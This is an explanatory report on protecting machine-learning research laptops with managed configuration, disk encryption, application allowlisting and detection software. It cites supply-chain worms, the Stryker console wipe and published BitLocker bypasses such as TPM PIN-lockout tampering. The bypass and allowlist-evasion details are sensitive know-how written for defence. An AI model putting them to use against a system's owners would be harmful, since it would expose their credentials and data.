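# Endpoint hardening, application allowlisting and detection on machine-learning research machines

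## What is being protected, and what are the four controls?

Endpoint security protects endpoints, the computers and phones that people work on, as opposed to servers and network devices. In organisations that develop AI, the endpoints that need the most thought are research machines, the laptops and workstations on which people write, run or launch machine-learning experiments. Four controls are common on these machines. Managed configuration lets the organisation impose and check settings from a central console. Disk encryption makes everything on a drive unreadable without a key. Allowlisting lets only approved programs run. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what happens on a machine, flags suspicious behaviour and lets defenders cut the machine off from the network.

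### What an intruder gains

An AI developer's most expensive files are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They can run to terabytes and are seldom stored on laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 framework from the American research institute RAND, recommends keeping them exclusively on servers at all but the lowest of its five security levels.

A research machine holds access to other systems. A researcher logs in to the code repository, the company chat, the cloud provider and the training cluster, and most of these logins leave a credential on the machine. Often it is a token, a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password until the token expires. An SSH key is a small file used to prove its owner's identity to a remote computer, and a cloud key lets a program start servers or read stored data. Anyone who copies these files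 can often act as the researcher from another computer, without passing the second login check that protects the password.

A worm that spread through open-source packages in May 2026 shows what thieves look for. VentureBeat reported 172 compromised packages on npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python code. The worm searched more than 100 file locations on a developer's workstation and collected cloud keys, SSH keys, tokens for code-hosting services, command history, and accounts for Kubernetes, which many organisations use to run jobs on clusters. It also targeted password managers and took the settings of AI coding agents and the tokens those agents use to reach other services.

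The same worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed some of the source-code repositories those employees could reach and stole a limited amount of credential material. The company found no sign that they had taken customer data or intellectual property. But the repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to mark its applications as genuine, so it replaced the certificates as a precaution and told all its Mac users to update. Losses can be far larger. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 by using one software developer's laptop at a supplier and the credentials on it.

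Source code and messages are worth stealing for their own sake. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. This know-how is valuable because better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It is also scattered across developers' hard drives, documents and collaboration tools, so the study counts compromised endpoints among the primary threats to it. A better training method may fit in one chat message, so stealing it can be faster and less visible in network traffic than copying terabytes of weights.

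An intruder can use a research machine to reach the model weights. If a researcher's account can start training jobs and read saved copies of a model, so can an intruder who holds that researcher's key. What else the intruder can reach depends on the limits the organisation has put on the account.

### The four controls and the stages of an intrusion

Managed configuration reduces the number of ways an attacker can get in. From the console, administrators can require prompt updates, turn on the firewall, restrict browser extensions and decide who has administrator rights. They can also see which machines no longer match the required settings, and checking this matters as much as applying the settings. OpenAI was partway through introducing stricter package settings when the worm arrived, and the two affected devices did not yet have the configuration that would have prevented the download.

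Disk encryption protects a machine that is off. The drive holds only scrambled data until someone starts the machine or logs in, which releases the key. This is the right protection against laptop theft, a risk for researchers who work in homes, shared offices and conference venues. Once the machine is running and unlocked, every program on it, including an intruder's, reads files in decrypted form.

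Allowlisting blocks every program that nobody has approved, whereas traditional antivirus software blocks only programs that match a list of known malware. The operating system or a security program enforces the allowlist by checking each program when it starts. This blocks new malware as well as old, but it also blocks a harmless tool that a researcher compiled a minute ago. The check does not cover what an approved program does after it starts.

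Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is designed on the assumption that some hostile code will run anyway. An agent on the machine records events such as program starts, file changes and network connections, and sends many of them to a central service. Analysts and automated systems then check these events for patterns that suggest an intrusion. Some products stop a suspicious program immediately. In other cases, the intruder can keep working until a person reads the alert and responds.

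These controls act at different points in an intrusion. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides an attack on an AI developer into three phases: initial compromise, moving or gaining permissions, and acquiring and removing the target data. For a single research machine, it helps to split the first phase into three, which gives five stages in total.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Controls that can act |
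|---|---|---|
| First code execution | Gets a program or script to start on the machine | Managed configuration, allowlisting, EDR |
| Persistence | Leaves an implant that restarts after a reboot or logout | Managed configuration, allowlisting, EDR |
| Credential theft | Copies tokens, keys and passwords | EDR; disk encryption if the intruder has stolen a machine that is off |
| Movement to other systems | Logs in to repositories, cloud accounts or the cluster | EDR, while the connection comes from the research machine |
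| Theft | Copies out code, messages or weights | EDR, under the same condition |

The stages at the top of the table have the most protection. Once an intruder has copied a valid token and uses it from another computer, none of the four controls on the research machine can detect this, and detection depends on the logs of the cloud provider, the repository and the cluster. An intrusion can also skip stages. A worm that collects keys within seconds of its first run has done its damage even if it never runs again. The worm of May 2026 copied credentials and, as VentureBeat reports, also installed itself in the coding tool Claude Code, so deleting the infected package did not remove it.

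### What "state-grade" means

RAND sorts hacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind each operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand operations of that size. These categories are more exact than "state-grade" and "nation-state", which vendors and commentators use loosely.

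| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-backed group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
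| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

State-grade means OC4 and OC5, the top two categories. Operations in these categories also draw on resources that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

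The categories describe operations, so the same state operator can appear at several points on the scale. A capable group that sends the same lure to thousands of people is running an operation closer to OC2. Even if a control stops one campaign by a state operator, it may not stop a dedicated team with a year to spend on one laboratory.

The budgets are also an imperfect guide to which attacks are affordable. RAND gives the example of a flaw allowing remote control of the Chrome browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop, which is half of an OC3 budget and a twentieth of an OC4 budget. But a state that already has the flaw, and the servers and software to exploit it, can reuse them on the next target at much lower cost, so defenders can't conclude from the initial price that an attack is too expensive to use on them.

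The claimed protection is less certain at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart most of its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more closely about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Much of the evidence on the upper categories is secret, and RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only some of those taking place. The levels apply to a whole system, including its buildings, staff and servers, so no laptop or security product can be "SL4" by itself. The requirements for endpoints at each level are left to the standards.

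The scale measures capability in people and weeks, an assumption that has become outdated since 2024 because AI agents now do part of the work. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (September 2026) reported on a financially motivated actor who used a system of AI agents to do this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five definitions unchanged in 2026, and these remain the common vocabulary, but a small team with good agents may now perform above the level the table assigns it.

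### Two routes onto the machine

State operators get their first code onto a research machine by two main routes, and the four controls fare very differently against them.

One route is to trick the user into running the code. The bait may be a coding test from a supposed employer, a tampered developer tool or a poisoned package. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that an interview of this kind preceded the October 2026 theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, which the FBI attributes to North Korea and North Korea denies. Supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, also take this route. The victim may have done nothing careless, but the code still runs because a person, or a tool that person launched, installed and started it.

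The other route is to exploit a zero-day, an undisclosed software flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. The intruder sends data that makes a program already on the machine, such as a browser or messaging application, carry out the intruder's instructions. Sometimes the user does not have to click on anything.

The difference matters most for allowlisting. An allowlist has a fair chance of correctly allowing or blocking an unfamiliar program, but when an intruder exploits a flaw in an approved browser, the browser has already passed the check. Managed configuration has a similar gap, since prompt updates fix known flaws but not undisclosed ones. EDR may detect what the intruder does next in either case, unless the intruder has gained control of the kernel, the core of the operating system on which the EDR software depends.

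The routes also differ in how much skill and money they require. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and software supply-chain compromise feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A state can be more patient, for example by assigning staff to conduct several rounds of a fake job interview. Using undisclosed flaws takes more skill or money. RAND lists discovering a single flaw separately from having ready access to many, and its experts disagreed widely about how feasible ready access was. Attackers can also combine the routes, for example by tricking a user into opening a file and then using a flaw to gain administrator rights.

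Some state operators steal passwords without compromising the target's computer. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) describes emails that proposed AI collaborations and then led targets to password-stealing websites. The security company Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, at a handful of organisations. This kind of attack runs no hostile program on the victim's computer, so an allowlist has nothing to block and EDR has little to record. Hardware login keys are a better defence because they do not work on a false site.

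### How a research machine differs from an office machine

The list of programs on an office machine is short and changes slowly. An accountant may use the same dozen applications for a year, so the IT department can approve each of them in advance. A machine-learning researcher may install several packages in a morning, many with dependencies the researcher has never heard of. Much of this code runs through an interpreter such as Python, which carries out instructions from text files that are not themselves executables. Compilers add to the difficulty because each build produces a new executable file. AI coding agents speed all of this up by installing packages and running commands on the researcher's behalf.

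EDR also has to assess more unusual behaviour on research machines. Debuggers read the memory of other programs, as malware does when it searches for passwords. Experiments start hundreds of processes at once, open connections to dozens of remote machines and move very large datasets. Any of these would deserve an alert on an accountant's laptop but may be routine on a research machine.

Many office fleets run mostly Windows, while researchers often prefer macOS or Linux, so a security team has to maintain separate policies for systems that offer different controls. Linux workstations with graphics processors (GPUs) are also harder to patch, because part of the GPU driver runs inside the kernel, and the driver has to match both the kernel version and the machine-learning libraries. An update that closes a security hole can stop a researcher's experiments from running, which gives people a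 reason to postpone it.

Researchers often ask for administrator rights to install drivers, system libraries or the container software that packages an experiment with everything it needs. The request is usually reasonable, but code run with those rights can change settings, add itself to the start-up sequence and, if the security software lacks protection against tampering, switch that software off.

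## What do managed configuration and disk encryption protect against?

An organisation can control many settings from its management console, including whether a researcher has administrator rights. The console is also a target, because an intruder who takes it over can use those settings to attack the whole fleet.

### From enrolment to refused access

Management starts with enrolment, which ties a machine to the organisation's management server. Apple and Microsoft both let organisations register the computers they buy. When a new laptop first goes online, Apple's or Microsoft's service directs it to the organisation's server, the researcher signs in, and the server issues a certificate that identifies the laptop from then on.

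The server then sends settings, which a Mac receives as configuration profiles, files that list required values such as the minimum password length. The server can digitally sign a profile so that the Mac can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. Windows receives equivalent settings over an encrypted connection. Linux has no standard management service of this kind, so teams often use general configuration tools such as Ansible or Puppet. A user with administrator rights can usually undo the settings these tools apply.

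The laptop periodically reports its state, including its system version, whether disk encryption is on and whether the security software is running. The server compares the report with the organisation's policy and marks the machine as compliant or non-compliant. When the researcher next logs in to the code repository or the cloud provider, the company's central login service checks that mark and refuses access if the machine is non-compliant. Without this last step, known as conditional access, a failed check would be recorded but would not block access.

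Conditional access has gaps that matter for research machines. Much of the compliance report comes from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the system can falsify it. The check also happens mainly at login, so a token the researcher obtained earlier may keep working until it expires. SSH keys and cloud keys often bypass the central login, and a training cluster that accepts an SSH key directly will admit a noncompliant laptop.

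Exceptions weaken the check too. On a research fleet, the exempted machines tend to be those with unusual drivers or experimental software, and they may hold the same cluster credentials as the rest. Anthropic lists managed laptop configurations, device health monitoring and device authorisation among its protections, but does not give the settings, and says it is still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses.

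### The settings that matter most

Installing patches quickly has become more important. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted about 1,090 flaws in Microsoft's November release, after about 1,400 in October. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, and Childs observes that AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting new flaws in closed-source software. Each release therefore helps attackers target machines that have not installed it. The one November flaw already under attack had a severity score of only 6.5 out of 10, so a team that rushed out only the highest-scoring patches would have left it open. This is a good reason to set a short deadline for all patches.

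Without standing administrator rights, researchers work in an ordinary account and gain extra rights only for a particular task and a limited time, which is less convenient. A malicious package that runs in the ordinary account can still read the researcher's own files and tokens, but it can't install a driver or switch off well-protected security software unless it exploits a flaw or tricks someone into approving the request.

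Drivers need their own restrictions because many of them run inside the kernel. A valid signature is a weak test of a driver's safety, since some old signed drivers have well-known flaws, so Windows also keeps a list of drivers to block. Browser extensions can do harm without kernel access, because an extension with broad permissions can read web pages and act inside the researcher's logged-in sessions. The console can limit people to a short list of approved extensions.

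A screen lock protects an unattended laptop from a person at the keyboard. Programs that are already running carry on behind it.

### What the machine checks as it starts

Secure boot makes a computer refuse start-up software that lacks a trusted signature. The firmware, the software built into the machine's main board, holds lists of trusted and revoked certificates. The firmware checks the boot loader before running it, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel can check its drivers. On Linux workstations the GPU driver may need an extra signing key, and some users turn secure boot off to avoid adding one. The console should report when they do.

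A valid signature identifies who issued a file, but it doesn't show that the file is current. Secure boot checks a file's certificate but not its version number, according to a report by unwire.hk (2026) on an attack against Windows. An old boot loader with a known flaw can therefore pass until somebody revokes its signing certificate or blocks that file.

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Most Windows and Linux laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor, either a separate chip or part of the main processor, that stores keys and keeps a set of protected registers. Before each start-up component runs, the previous one computes its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and sends that to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register:

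new value = hash(old value ‖ fingerprint of the component)

The sign ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end. Each result depends on everything before it, so a malicious component can add entries but can't erase its own or choose the final value. The start-up registers reset only when the machine restarts. The measurements usually cover the firmware and its settings, the secure boot certificates and the boot loader, and on some systems the kernel and the first drivers.

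Remote attestation lets a server check this record:

1. The server sends the laptop a random number.
2. The TPM signs the number and the register values with a key that never leaves the TPM in usable form.
3. The laptop returns the signature with a log of the measured components.
4. The server verifies the signature, recalculates the register values from the log and compares the entries with the versions it accepts.

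The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an earlier valid answer. Macs have no TPM, but recent models support a comparable check through the Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor. Apple's servers certify the machine's identity and some of its security settings.

A passing result is good evidence that a genuine TPM recorded an approved start-up sequence, and it is harder to fake than the operating system's own report. It doesn't prove that the approved components are free of flaws, and it normally doesn't cover what happens after start-up. If a researcher later installs a poisoned Python package, the start-up registers stay the same. Malware in the firmware may also escape detection if it runs before the code that takes the measurements.

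### Disk encryption as a chain of keys

Disk encryption uses a chain of keys. A data key encrypts the contents of the drive, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key, which the drive stores only in encrypted form. A security chip, a secret known to the user, or both protect the wrapping key. A researcher can change a password without re-encrypting a terabyte of files, because the data key stays the same and only its protection changes. An administrator can also make a drive unreadable within seconds by destroying every copy of the keys.

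The three common systems differ mainly in the last link of the chain.

| System | What protects the wrapping key | What a person supplies at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| FileVault (macOS) | The Secure Enclave, which combines the user's password with a secret built into the chip | The login password |
| BitLocker (Windows) | Usually the TPM, which checks the start-up measurements | Nothing by default; a PIN if the organisation requires one |
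| LUKS (Linux) | Usually a passphrase; a TPM or hardware key is optional | Usually the passphrase |

A thief who steals a recent Mac has to guess the password on that Mac, where the Secure Enclave limits the rate of guesses. A thief who has a LUKS drive can copy the encrypted keys and guess the passphrase on as many computers as they can afford. LUKS deliberately slows each guess, but the passphrase still has to be long. Recent Macs encrypt their internal drives even with FileVault off, but the hardware then releases the key without a password, so the console should still require FileVault.

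By default, BitLocker relies on sealed storage, in which the TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only under set conditions, as Werling, Prein and colleagues explain in *Hello Again* (2026). If the start-up measurements match a known-good state, the TPM releases the key and Windows starts without asking the user for anything. If they don't match, which can happen without any attack, the user needs a long recovery key. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Windows Server 2025 BitLocker Recovery Issue in June 2026 Updates* (2026) describes how April's security updates made some servers with a particular combination of settings require their recovery keys on the next restart. Organisations therefore keep copies of these keys centrally, and anyone who can read the copies can unlock the drives.

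### One laptop in three states

A researcher's Windows laptop might hold a private code repository, an SSH key for the training cluster and a browser logged in to the company chat. In this example, BitLocker encrypts the drive and requires a PIN at start-up.

While the laptop is off, a thief who removes the drive finds encrypted data and a few small unencrypted partitions with start-up and recovery software. The TPM won't release the key without the PIN. An implant on the drive can't read anything either, because it can't run while the laptop is off. If the organisation had not required a PIN, the drive would unlock before the login screen when the thief switched the laptop on. The thief could then look for a flaw in that screen or in the recovery software.

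Closing the lid usually puts the laptop to sleep. Its memory stays powered and still holds the disk key, open documents and login tokens. Waking the laptop doesn't require the start-up PIN, so the thief must either get past the lock screen or extract the contents of memory with specialist equipment. An implant mostly pauses during sleep, but it resumes when the laptop wakes and can read files while the screen is still locked. Hibernation is safer for travel because it saves the contents of memory to the encrypted drive and cuts the power, so the next start requires the PIN.

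Once the researcher has unlocked the laptop, a thief who snatches it or an implant running in the researcher's account can open anything the researcher can. When a program requests a file, Windows checks whether the account has permission. BitLocker works below that check, so it decrypts files for a credential stealer just as it does for a text editor. The implant can therefore copy the researcher's SSH key without the PIN or the disk key, and FileVault and LUKS offer no more protection at this point. The worm of May 2026 could have taken the same credentials from an encrypted laptop as from an unencrypted one. A hardware login key protects the SSH key better because the secret part stays inside the device, where malware can't copy it, but malware may still misuse a connection that the researcher has opened.

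### Published weaknesses in BitLocker

Microsoft designed BitLocker to protect the data on a stolen laptop. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) describes the expected attacker as a common thief who has the machine but no login credentials. Several flaws published in 2025 and 2026 give such a thief access to the files without breaking the encryption.

Leviev and other Microsoft researchers examined the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate copy of Windows that repairs a damaged system. It gets automatic access to the encrypted drive as long as its own software is unmodified, so it can make repairs without a recovery key. But it reads some files from unencrypted partitions, where a thief can change them. The researchers found several ways to reach the unlocked drive by altering those files, and Microsoft fixed the flaws in July 2025.

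Even after the fix, unwire.hk reported in May 2026 that the security company Intrinsec had released a tool that reaches the encrypted files on fully updated Windows 11 machines in under five minutes. The tool loads older Microsoft start-up software that secure boot still trusts. Revoking the old certificate for that software would close this gap, but the same certificate covers much legitimate software. Microsoft's *The June 2026 Windows security update is now available* (2026) describes a gradual rollout of new certificates, which machines receive only after showing signs that the update will succeed. Microsoft had already recommended a start-up PIN and a separate protection against downgrades after the 2025 flaws, according to iTnews' *"BitUnlocker" full-volume encryption bypass found by Microsoft researchers*.

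Another flaw in the recovery environment, called YellowKey, became public in May 2026 before Microsoft had a fix. Help Net Security's *Microsoft provides mitigation for “YellowKey” BitLocker bypass flaw (CVE-2026-45585)* (2026) reported the company's interim advice about a week later, and the June update fixed the flaw. NCSC Ireland's *Security Feature bypass in Windows OS(Multiple)* (2026) said that laptops relying on the TPM alone were at higher risk and that a start-up PIN mitigates the flaw. It is unclear how much attackers used it. Sophos (2026) described it as already exploited, while the Irish advisory said it was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

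In November a researcher published FastUnlock, an attack on laptops that have started up but still show the lock screen. TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) reported on November 21 that no patch existed and that the attack needs physical access and at least one account linked to an online Microsoft account. A start-up PIN would probably protect a laptop that is off, though nobody had tested this. It can't protect a laptop after the owner has entered the PIN and closed the lid.

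The start-up PIN is therefore the most useful single change to BitLocker's default, but a short PIN depends on the TPM to limit guessing. By default, according to Microsoft, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes. Trying all one million six-digit PINs at that rate would take about 19 years. Werling and colleagues opened laptops and tampered with the storage that holds the count of wrong guesses, so that the count kept returning to an earlier value. Their equipment could then try 34.1 PINs a minute, enough to try every six-digit PIN in about 20 days. Trying every eight-digit PIN at that rate would take about six years.

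The same weakness affects the Windows Hello PIN, which unlocks the screen and can also unlock a company's single sign-on. The longest it could take to find a four-digit Hello PIN falls from 69 days to 40 hours. These times are calculated from measured speeds; in the demonstrations, the researchers had set the PINs themselves and found each within 236 tries. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that the processor maker AMD has confirmed a flaw in its firmware and plans fixes for most affected chips by February 2027. The memory-chip maker Winbond, whose chips have a separate flaw, had not committed to a fix when Werling and colleagues published. Werling and colleagues advise adding at least two digits to both Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs.

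A state operator has ample means to carry out an attack that needs a stolen laptop, custom hardware and several days of guessing. If the researcher reports the theft promptly, the organisation can revoke the laptop's tokens and keys before the guessing succeeds, but an attacker who gets in can still read the source code on the drive.

### The management console as a target

The management console can change settings, run scripts and erase machines across a whole fleet, because enrolment configures each machine to accept the console's commands. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Intune, its management service, that a single compromised administrator account can affect an organisation's entire environment.

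This happened to the American medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) confirmed that an intruder had used Intune to wipe its systems, leaving laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) relayed an employee's account that the wipe also reached personal phones with the company's email on them. According to MassDevice, the attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems. MassDevice also reports that Stryker's manufacturing was fully running again by April 9 and that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results.

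Stryker at first found no malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on March 23 that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity. The file could not spread. The wipe came through the company's own management service. Disk encryption does not protect against a command to erase the disk, and an allowlist on each laptop would not stop the wipe because no unfamiliar program runs on the laptop.

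The attack also appears to be linked to the Iranian state. A persona called Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled the website that carried the claim. The department's announcement doesn't name the victim, but The Record identifies it as Stryker.

Organisations notice a mass wipe at once. A state operator who wants an AI developer's code or weights has more to gain from quieter uses of the console, such as weakening the settings on a few researchers' laptops or sending those machines a script that runs with high privileges. On the laptop, either would look like ordinary administration. EDR might still detect what the script does, unless the intruder has also used the console to exempt the script.

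The official advice aims to stop one stolen account from doing all this. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to give each administrator only the permissions the job requires, to use login methods that resist phishing, and to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions. Microsoft (2026) had already published more detailed advice. It recommends that administrator roles expire after a set time and cover only certain groups of devices, so an AI developer could assign different administrators to research machines and office laptops. It also recommends that administrators work from compliant, specially hardened machines, and that a second administrator approve wipes, scripts and changes to administrator roles. The approval rule also applies to automated requests, so an intruder can't avoid it by writing a program instead of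 using the console.

Requiring a second approval stops an intruder who has one administrator's account, but not one who has two or who obtains an emergency account exempt from the rule. It also adds little if the approver accepts every request without checking it. Ordinary habits make administrators' accounts easier to steal. The consultancy TrustedSec describes organisations where the Intune role is permanent and people use it from an everyday laptop, with dozens of browser tabs open and extensions of doubtful origin. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that CISA's measures are necessary but don't fully address the wider architecture, and that organisations should protect the console at the same top tier as the systems that control everyone's logins. For an AI developer, that would mean guarding the laptops of a few IT administrators at least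 as closely as those of the researchers.

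## How does an allowlist decide what may run?

Managed configuration limits who can install software on a research machine. An allowlist acts later, at the moment a program starts.

### From request to verdict

When a researcher opens a code editor on a Mac that runs Santa, an open-source allowlisting program, macOS pauses the launch until Santa allows or blocks it. Linux can pause a launch in a similar way. According to the Linux manual page *fanotify(7)*, the kernel sends a security program a request to allow or refuse access to a file, and the program must write back an answer. Bobrowski added a version of this request for files that are about to run. The kernel permits nothing further with the file until it receives the answer.

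While the launch is paused, Santa identifies the file. It computes the file's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that measured boot uses. It also reads the code signature, which the developer made with a private key, and the certificate that links that key to a named developer. The signature covers the program's contents, so it no longer matches if someone changes the program later. An unsigned file has no developer's name attached, so Santa can identify it only by its hash and location.

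Santa then looks for a matching rule. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, part of Santa's manual, gives a strict order that runs from the narrowest rule to the broadest:

1. The hash of the signed code, which identifies one version of a program.
2. The hash of the whole file.
3. The signing ID, a name the developer gives the program, combined with the developer's own ID.
4. The certificate that signed the program.
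5. The team ID, which Apple issues to a developer and which covers everything that developer signs.

The code repository for North Pole Security's *Santa* describes a rule database on the Mac itself, so a launch doesn't have to wait for a server. The first rule that matches a file decides whether it may run. If no rule matches, Santa checks the file's path against patterns the administrators have set, and it can also refuse any file with an invalid signature. A file that still has no verdict gets the default for the current mode, which in Lockdown mode is refusal. Santa then lets the program start, or blocks it and shows the researcher a message. It stores each approval so that the next launch is faster.

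App Control for Business, the main allowlisting system on Windows, uses a different order. According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, it first blocks any file that matches a deny rule, then runs any file that matches an allow rule. If no rule matches, it looks for a mark left by a trusted installer or an earlier reputation check. If there is no mark, it can look up the file's reputation online. It blocks any file that none of these steps allows.

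In Santa, administrators can block everything from one publisher and still allow a single product, because the narrower rule takes precedence. On Windows, a deny rule overrides every allow rule, so a broad deny rule can't have exceptions. Microsoft advises making deny rules as specific as practical.

### What a rule can recognise

| Rule type | What it approves | Upkeep | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
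| File hash | One exact version of a file | High, because every update needs a new entry | Blocks legitimate updates until someone approves them |
| Certificate or developer ID | Everything signed under that identity | Low, because most updates pass | Approves malware signed with a stolen key, and old versions with known flaws |
| Path | Whatever is in a certain place | Very low | Approves anything an intruder manages to put there |
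| Trusted installer | Software that an approved tool installed | Low if all software arrives that way | Approves harmful software if an intruder controls the tool |
| Reputation | Files that an online service considers safe | Very low | Misjudges some files and doesn't know in-house tools |

A hash rule is the most exact kind, but the hash can be calculated in several ways. App Control normally leaves out the signature, so a developer can re-sign a program without changing its hash. macOS verifies signed code piece by piece as it loads, so an altered file can start if the altered piece never loads. Santa therefore applies its signed-code hash rules only to programs that use Apple's Hardened Runtime, a set of protections under which macOS kills a program once it finds tampering.

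Rules based on a developer's identity are much easier to maintain, but they allow everything the developer signs. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates after the worm of May 2026 partly because malware signed with a stolen certificate would have passed any rule that allowed that certificate. Replacing a certificate doesn't by itself remove the old one from other organisations' allowlists. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked, so administrators have to delete or block the old one themselves. App Control has an option to treat programs with revoked certificates as unsigned.

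Old versions cause the same problem here as old boot loaders did for BitLocker, but administrators can narrow the rule. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, which uses App Control's former name, describes rules that combine a publisher with a minimum version number. Santa can require a signature made after a given date. However, App Control can't apply signature rules to files signed with elliptic-curve keys, a common modern type, so those files need another kind of rule, such as a hash rule.

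The security of a path rule depends on who can write to the folder. By default, App Control accepts a path rule only where administrators alone can write, and Microsoft considers these rules best suited to machines whose users mostly lack administrator rights. Many researchers have those rights, and malicious code that obtains them can put a program in an approved folder. Wildcards can also match unintended folders. In one Microsoft example, a pattern meant for a software-deployment folder also matches a folder inside a user's downloads.

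With a trusted installer, administrators don't have to list each file. Once they turn the feature on, Windows tags the applications that Intune installs, and App Control allows the tagged applications to run. Windows doesn't tag software that was already on the laptop, so that software needs its own rules. The method also makes the management console more valuable to an intruder, who could use it to install a program that the allowlist would approve automatically.

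Reputation is the loosest of the five. Microsoft offers it to organisations that have little control over what their users install, as is the case in many research groups. But the service relies on cloud-based AI models, and Microsoft advises against depending on it for important applications. It can also approve too much. If an installer opens the new program when it finishes, the files that program writes during its first run may inherit the approval. A tool that a researcher has just built has no reputation, so the service won't approve it.

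### One set of rules, four files

In this example, Santa runs in Lockdown mode on a researcher's Mac. The administrators have approved a code editor by its signing ID and turned on the option that blocks files with invalid signatures. No other rule applies to the files below.

| File | What Santa finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The editor, version 5 | A valid signature and the approved signing ID | Runs |
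| The editor, version 6 | A new hash but the same signing ID | Runs |
| An unsigned download | No signature and no rule for its hash | Blocked |
| A copy of the editor that someone has altered | A new hash and a signature that no longer matches the contents | Blocked |

If the administrators had approved version 5 by its hash instead, version 6 would not start until they added another entry. A hash rule is more useful here for revoking approval. If version 5 turns out to have a serious flaw, the administrators can block its hash. Santa checks hashes before signing IDs, so version 5 stops working while version 6 continues to run.

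### Trial runs and enforcement

Most allowlisting tools have an audit mode, in which unapproved programs run and the tool logs what it would have blocked. Administrators review the log, write rules for the legitimate programs and then switch to enforcement. Santa's equivalent is Monitor mode. In the example above, the unsigned download would have run in Monitor mode, but Santa would still have refused the altered editor, because it checks for invalid signatures before it applies the mode.

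An allowlist in audit mode may help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop an implant from starting. An organisation can therefore have the software on every laptop and block nothing, so a security team should report how many machines enforce the rules as well as how many have the software.

Santa also has a Standalone mode, which blocks an unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or a password. The mode suits people who install new tools every day, and it stops malware that tries to start unnoticed. It offers much less protection against a fake job interview, where the victim wants the program to run.

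A trial in App Control's audit mode doesn't reveal every problem, and it can cause some. Audit mode can change how some scripts run, and it slows some machines because Windows doesn't reuse stored verdicts for policies in that mode. One check on applications built with Microsoft's .NET framework takes effect only under enforcement and leaves no log entry, so an application can pass the trial and then malfunction once the policy is enforced. Blocking a driver by mistake is worse because it can stop the computer from starting. Administrators can set Windows to fall back to audit mode in that case, which keeps the machine usable but leaves the policy unenforced.

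*Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (Norman and Koehler, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of initial allowlist: a "bottom-up" list, which approves whatever is already on each machine, and a "top-down" list of software that the organisation knows to be good. The bottom-up method causes little disruption at the start, but if a machine already has an implant, the implant goes on the list. The same can happen when administrators approve audit-log entries in bulk. A freshly installed laptop is a safer starting point than one that a researcher has used for two years.

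### Santa, App Control and AppLocker

Santa began at Google, where it has protected the company's Macs for more than a decade. North Pole Security now maintains it and sells Workshop, a management product built around it. Organisations that still use Google's original version should check where their updates come from.

Recent versions of Santa can attach conditions to a rule, such as requiring a touch on a hardware key before a program starts. For Workshop customers, Santa has also been able since version 2026.9 to label a run of the coding agent Claude Code and everything that run starts. Administrators can then write stricter rules for programs launched by the agent than for the same programs launched by the researcher. Santa's launch check covers compiled programs, but not the libraries they load afterwards or the scripts that an approved interpreter reads.

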